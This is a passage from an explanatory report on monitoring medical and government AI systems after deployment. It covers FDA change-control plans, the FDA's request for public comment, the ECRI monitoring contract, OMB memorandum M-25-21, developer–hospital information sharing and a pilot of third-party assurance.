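3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
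5. When the developer later makes a change, it checks that the plan lists it and that the update has met the pass mark by the agreed method. If so, it documents the change and releases it without a new application. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary rules, and may need one.

Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, has been through this process. The FDA authorised its plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a later update, which had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the retraining, tuning and final test sets, so that overlap between them could not inflate the model's scores. They also compared the two versions in subgroups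 of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse.

Requiring each update to meet the original targets prevents a slow decline that comparisons with the previous version alone could miss. If each version could be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90% to 70% even though every update passed. The FDA therefore expects developers to compare an updated device with both the original and the previous version.

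Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a useless update passes by luck. If a developer tries 20 such updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to keep test data away from the people training the model, record unresolved failures and abandon the updates that caused them. A developer may repeat a test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. This is reasonable when a file was corrupt, but it depends on an honest diagnosis by a company that wants to release its update.

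A plan works only for changes that the developer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that foreseeing them is often not possible for innovative devices. A plan suits yearly retraining on new scans better than it suits a product built on someone else's language model, which the supplier may replace at short notice. A plan can also name drift as a trigger for retraining, but the developer still has to notice that conditions have changed.

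### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked the public how to check AI devices once they are in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency said that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures and data sources people use after deployment, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance falls, and how users' habits affect the results. It was most interested in methods already working at scale. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stated that it was not proposing new policy.

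Device makers replied that they already had enough rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes trade associations that pointed to their duties to handle complaints, deal with faulty products and act on feedback. The American Hospital Association wanted the incident report form redesigned, because it has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for a model whose patients no longer resemble those in its training data.

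The hospitals have the stronger argument here. Complaints reveal only the faults that somebody notices, and a sepsis model that starts to miss one more case in ten produces no error message. A doctor who treats one of those patients late may never connect the delay to the software. But the hospitals' position also served their own interests. The association wanted monitoring standards for vendors, and asked the FDA to exempt tools that only support a clinician's decision, some of which hospitals build themselves.

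Several things have happened since, none of which yet obliges anyone to monitor more than before:

- In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with monitoring after release among its topics. It drew more than 500 comments and a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.
- In October, the FDA published its priorities for the year ahead. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it aims to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle, a draft since January 2025, and to draft advice on generative AI.
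- In November, the head of ECRI, a non-profit that works on health care safety, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals, as reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) announced the contract formally on 3 December.

The ECRI project could provide evidence that is missing from complaints. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If collection starts only when recruitment ends, the first full year of data will not be complete until spring 2028. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better than average at maintaining their software, which would make the devices look more reliable on the dashboards than they are elsewhere.

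### Governments that use AI themselves

The UK Ministry of Defence includes a continuing duty to check in its definition of reliability. As quoted in *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training tool for project teams, the definition requires systems to "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters". The ministry also requires regular review and testing of those parameters, particularly as systems learn and evolve or are deployed in new contexts.

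Under the standard engineering definition, an engineer who fixes the conditions and the pass mark can say that a drone's image recognition was reliable over the desert and is untested over a forest. Under the ministry's definition, moving the drone to the forest obliges somebody to check the system again and ask whether the old pass mark still makes sense there. The definition doesn't set a review interval or assign the work, so its effect depends on the procedures around it.

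US federal agencies have more specific duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The duties cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, then monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its context or its data. The monitoring must include periodic human review. Agencies had a year to put the memorandum's minimum practices in place, and must stop using high-impact systems that fall short.

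M-25-21 is stricter than a general promise of review because it can require an agency to stop using a system, though there are exceptions. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations, and limited pilots can be exempt. The British definition covers a wider range of systems but doesn't require an organisation to stop using one if a review is missed. In both countries, the organisation that wants to use the system also has a large part in judging whether it still works.

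The memorandum acknowledges that an agency, like most deployers, may be unable to see a vendor's code, model or data. The agency must then test the system another way, such as by querying it and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

### What developers and hospitals each know

A developer knows its model and a deployer sees what happens when people use it. For an AI system that looks for fractures on X-rays, the information might be split like this:

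| Information | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and known weaknesses | Yes | Only what the developer discloses |
| Date and content of each update | Yes | Only if the developer announces it |
| New scanners, staff or record-keeping | Rarely | Yes |
| Fractures that doctors found later | Only if hospitals share them | Yes, unless the patient went elsewhere |
| Whether doctors followed the output | Partly, from software logs | Yes, if somebody checks |
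| Results at other hospitals | If it collects them | Rarely |

Suppose an update raises the share of fractures the system misses from 5% to 8%. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 380 cases, as it did for the airline's refund agent. A hospital that sees 20 fractures a week would need 19 weeks to collect that many. If fifty such hospitals sent their results to the developer, they would supply enough cases in under three days, not counting the time it takes to learn which fractures the system had missed.

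Pooling can also hide a fault. If a new scanner at one of the 50 hospitals raises the miss rate there from 5% to 30%, the average across all of them rises only to 5.5%. The developer would probably attribute that to chance, while the hospital could see the problem within weeks. So the developer needs to examine each site as well as the total, and the hospital has to keep checking even when the developer's figures look good.

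Many US hospitals have not tested their predictive models on their own data. Paige Nong and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have done these evaluations. A hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch, so the figures are an upper limit on how many were checking repeatedly in 2023. The shares may well have risen since then.

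Lack of money explains some of this. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that many rural and other poorly funded hospitals have not adopted AI tools, partly because they lack the staff to oversee them. It argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, since hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in a "black box". That is fair for faults in the model, but less fair for a fault that begins when a hospital changes how its nurses enter data, which the vendor may have no way of seeing.

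Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, wants buyers to decide before deployment who has the authority to act. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: overriding the system in a single case, suspending it across a unit, and judging it safe to switch back on. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray gives much protection, because a hospital can't learn from a brief glance how often its reviewers catch serious errors. It would have to audit the reviewers to find out.

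A contract could combine the developer's evidence with the hospital's. The developer would attach a version number to every output and announce updates before releasing them. The hospital would report the confirmed diagnosis for a random sample of patients, including some in whom the system had found nothing. They would also agree on the miss rate at which the hospital could stop using the product and paying for it. This last term matters because a hospital with a five-year licence and a developer with a sales target both have reasons not to check closely for misses.

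### An outside assessor

Independent assessors would have less to lose from bad news. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of a procedure they could follow. In the paper, "assurance" means examining both how an organisation built and runs a system and the system's results, at several points in the lifecycle. The assessor works with four documents: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, a set of interview questions for each role, a grid for scoring each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template for the final report. Organisations that do not give the assessor enough access to judge receive the lowest overall grade.

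The team tried the procedure on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each, and then asked six experts to comment on the method.

The interviews found problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built the document tagger because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tagger was feasible. The company had not properly consulted the employees who were meant to use it, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the system wanted to know its effect on applicants but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost people who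 knew why earlier decisions had been made.

The six experts mostly considered the procedure comprehensive and usable, though some warned that assessors might judge the same system differently. However, the trial is weak evidence that outside assurance keeps deployed systems reliable. The company had already shut down the document tagger, and the housing system was still in testing, so neither was in routine use. Kim and colleagues ran both pilots themselves and collected no data on the systems' performance, which left half of their method untried. They did not interview anyone in need of housing. Part of their funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market in AI assurance. They acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies that follow systems over time and compare teams that use the procedure with teams that don't.

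Persuading companies to take part may be harder than improving the method. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car manufacturer, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third party, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues suggest starting early, when problems are cheaper to fix, and perhaps publishing the reports so that companies benefit from a good one. Early assessment would have saved the company the cost of a tool nobody wanted, but it can't detect an update that goes wrong three years later. To detect that, an assessor would need the developer's record of changes and the deployer's record of outcomes. Companies that refuse to be assessed are unlikely to hand over either record unless a regulator makes it a condition of approval or a large customer makes it a condition of purchase.
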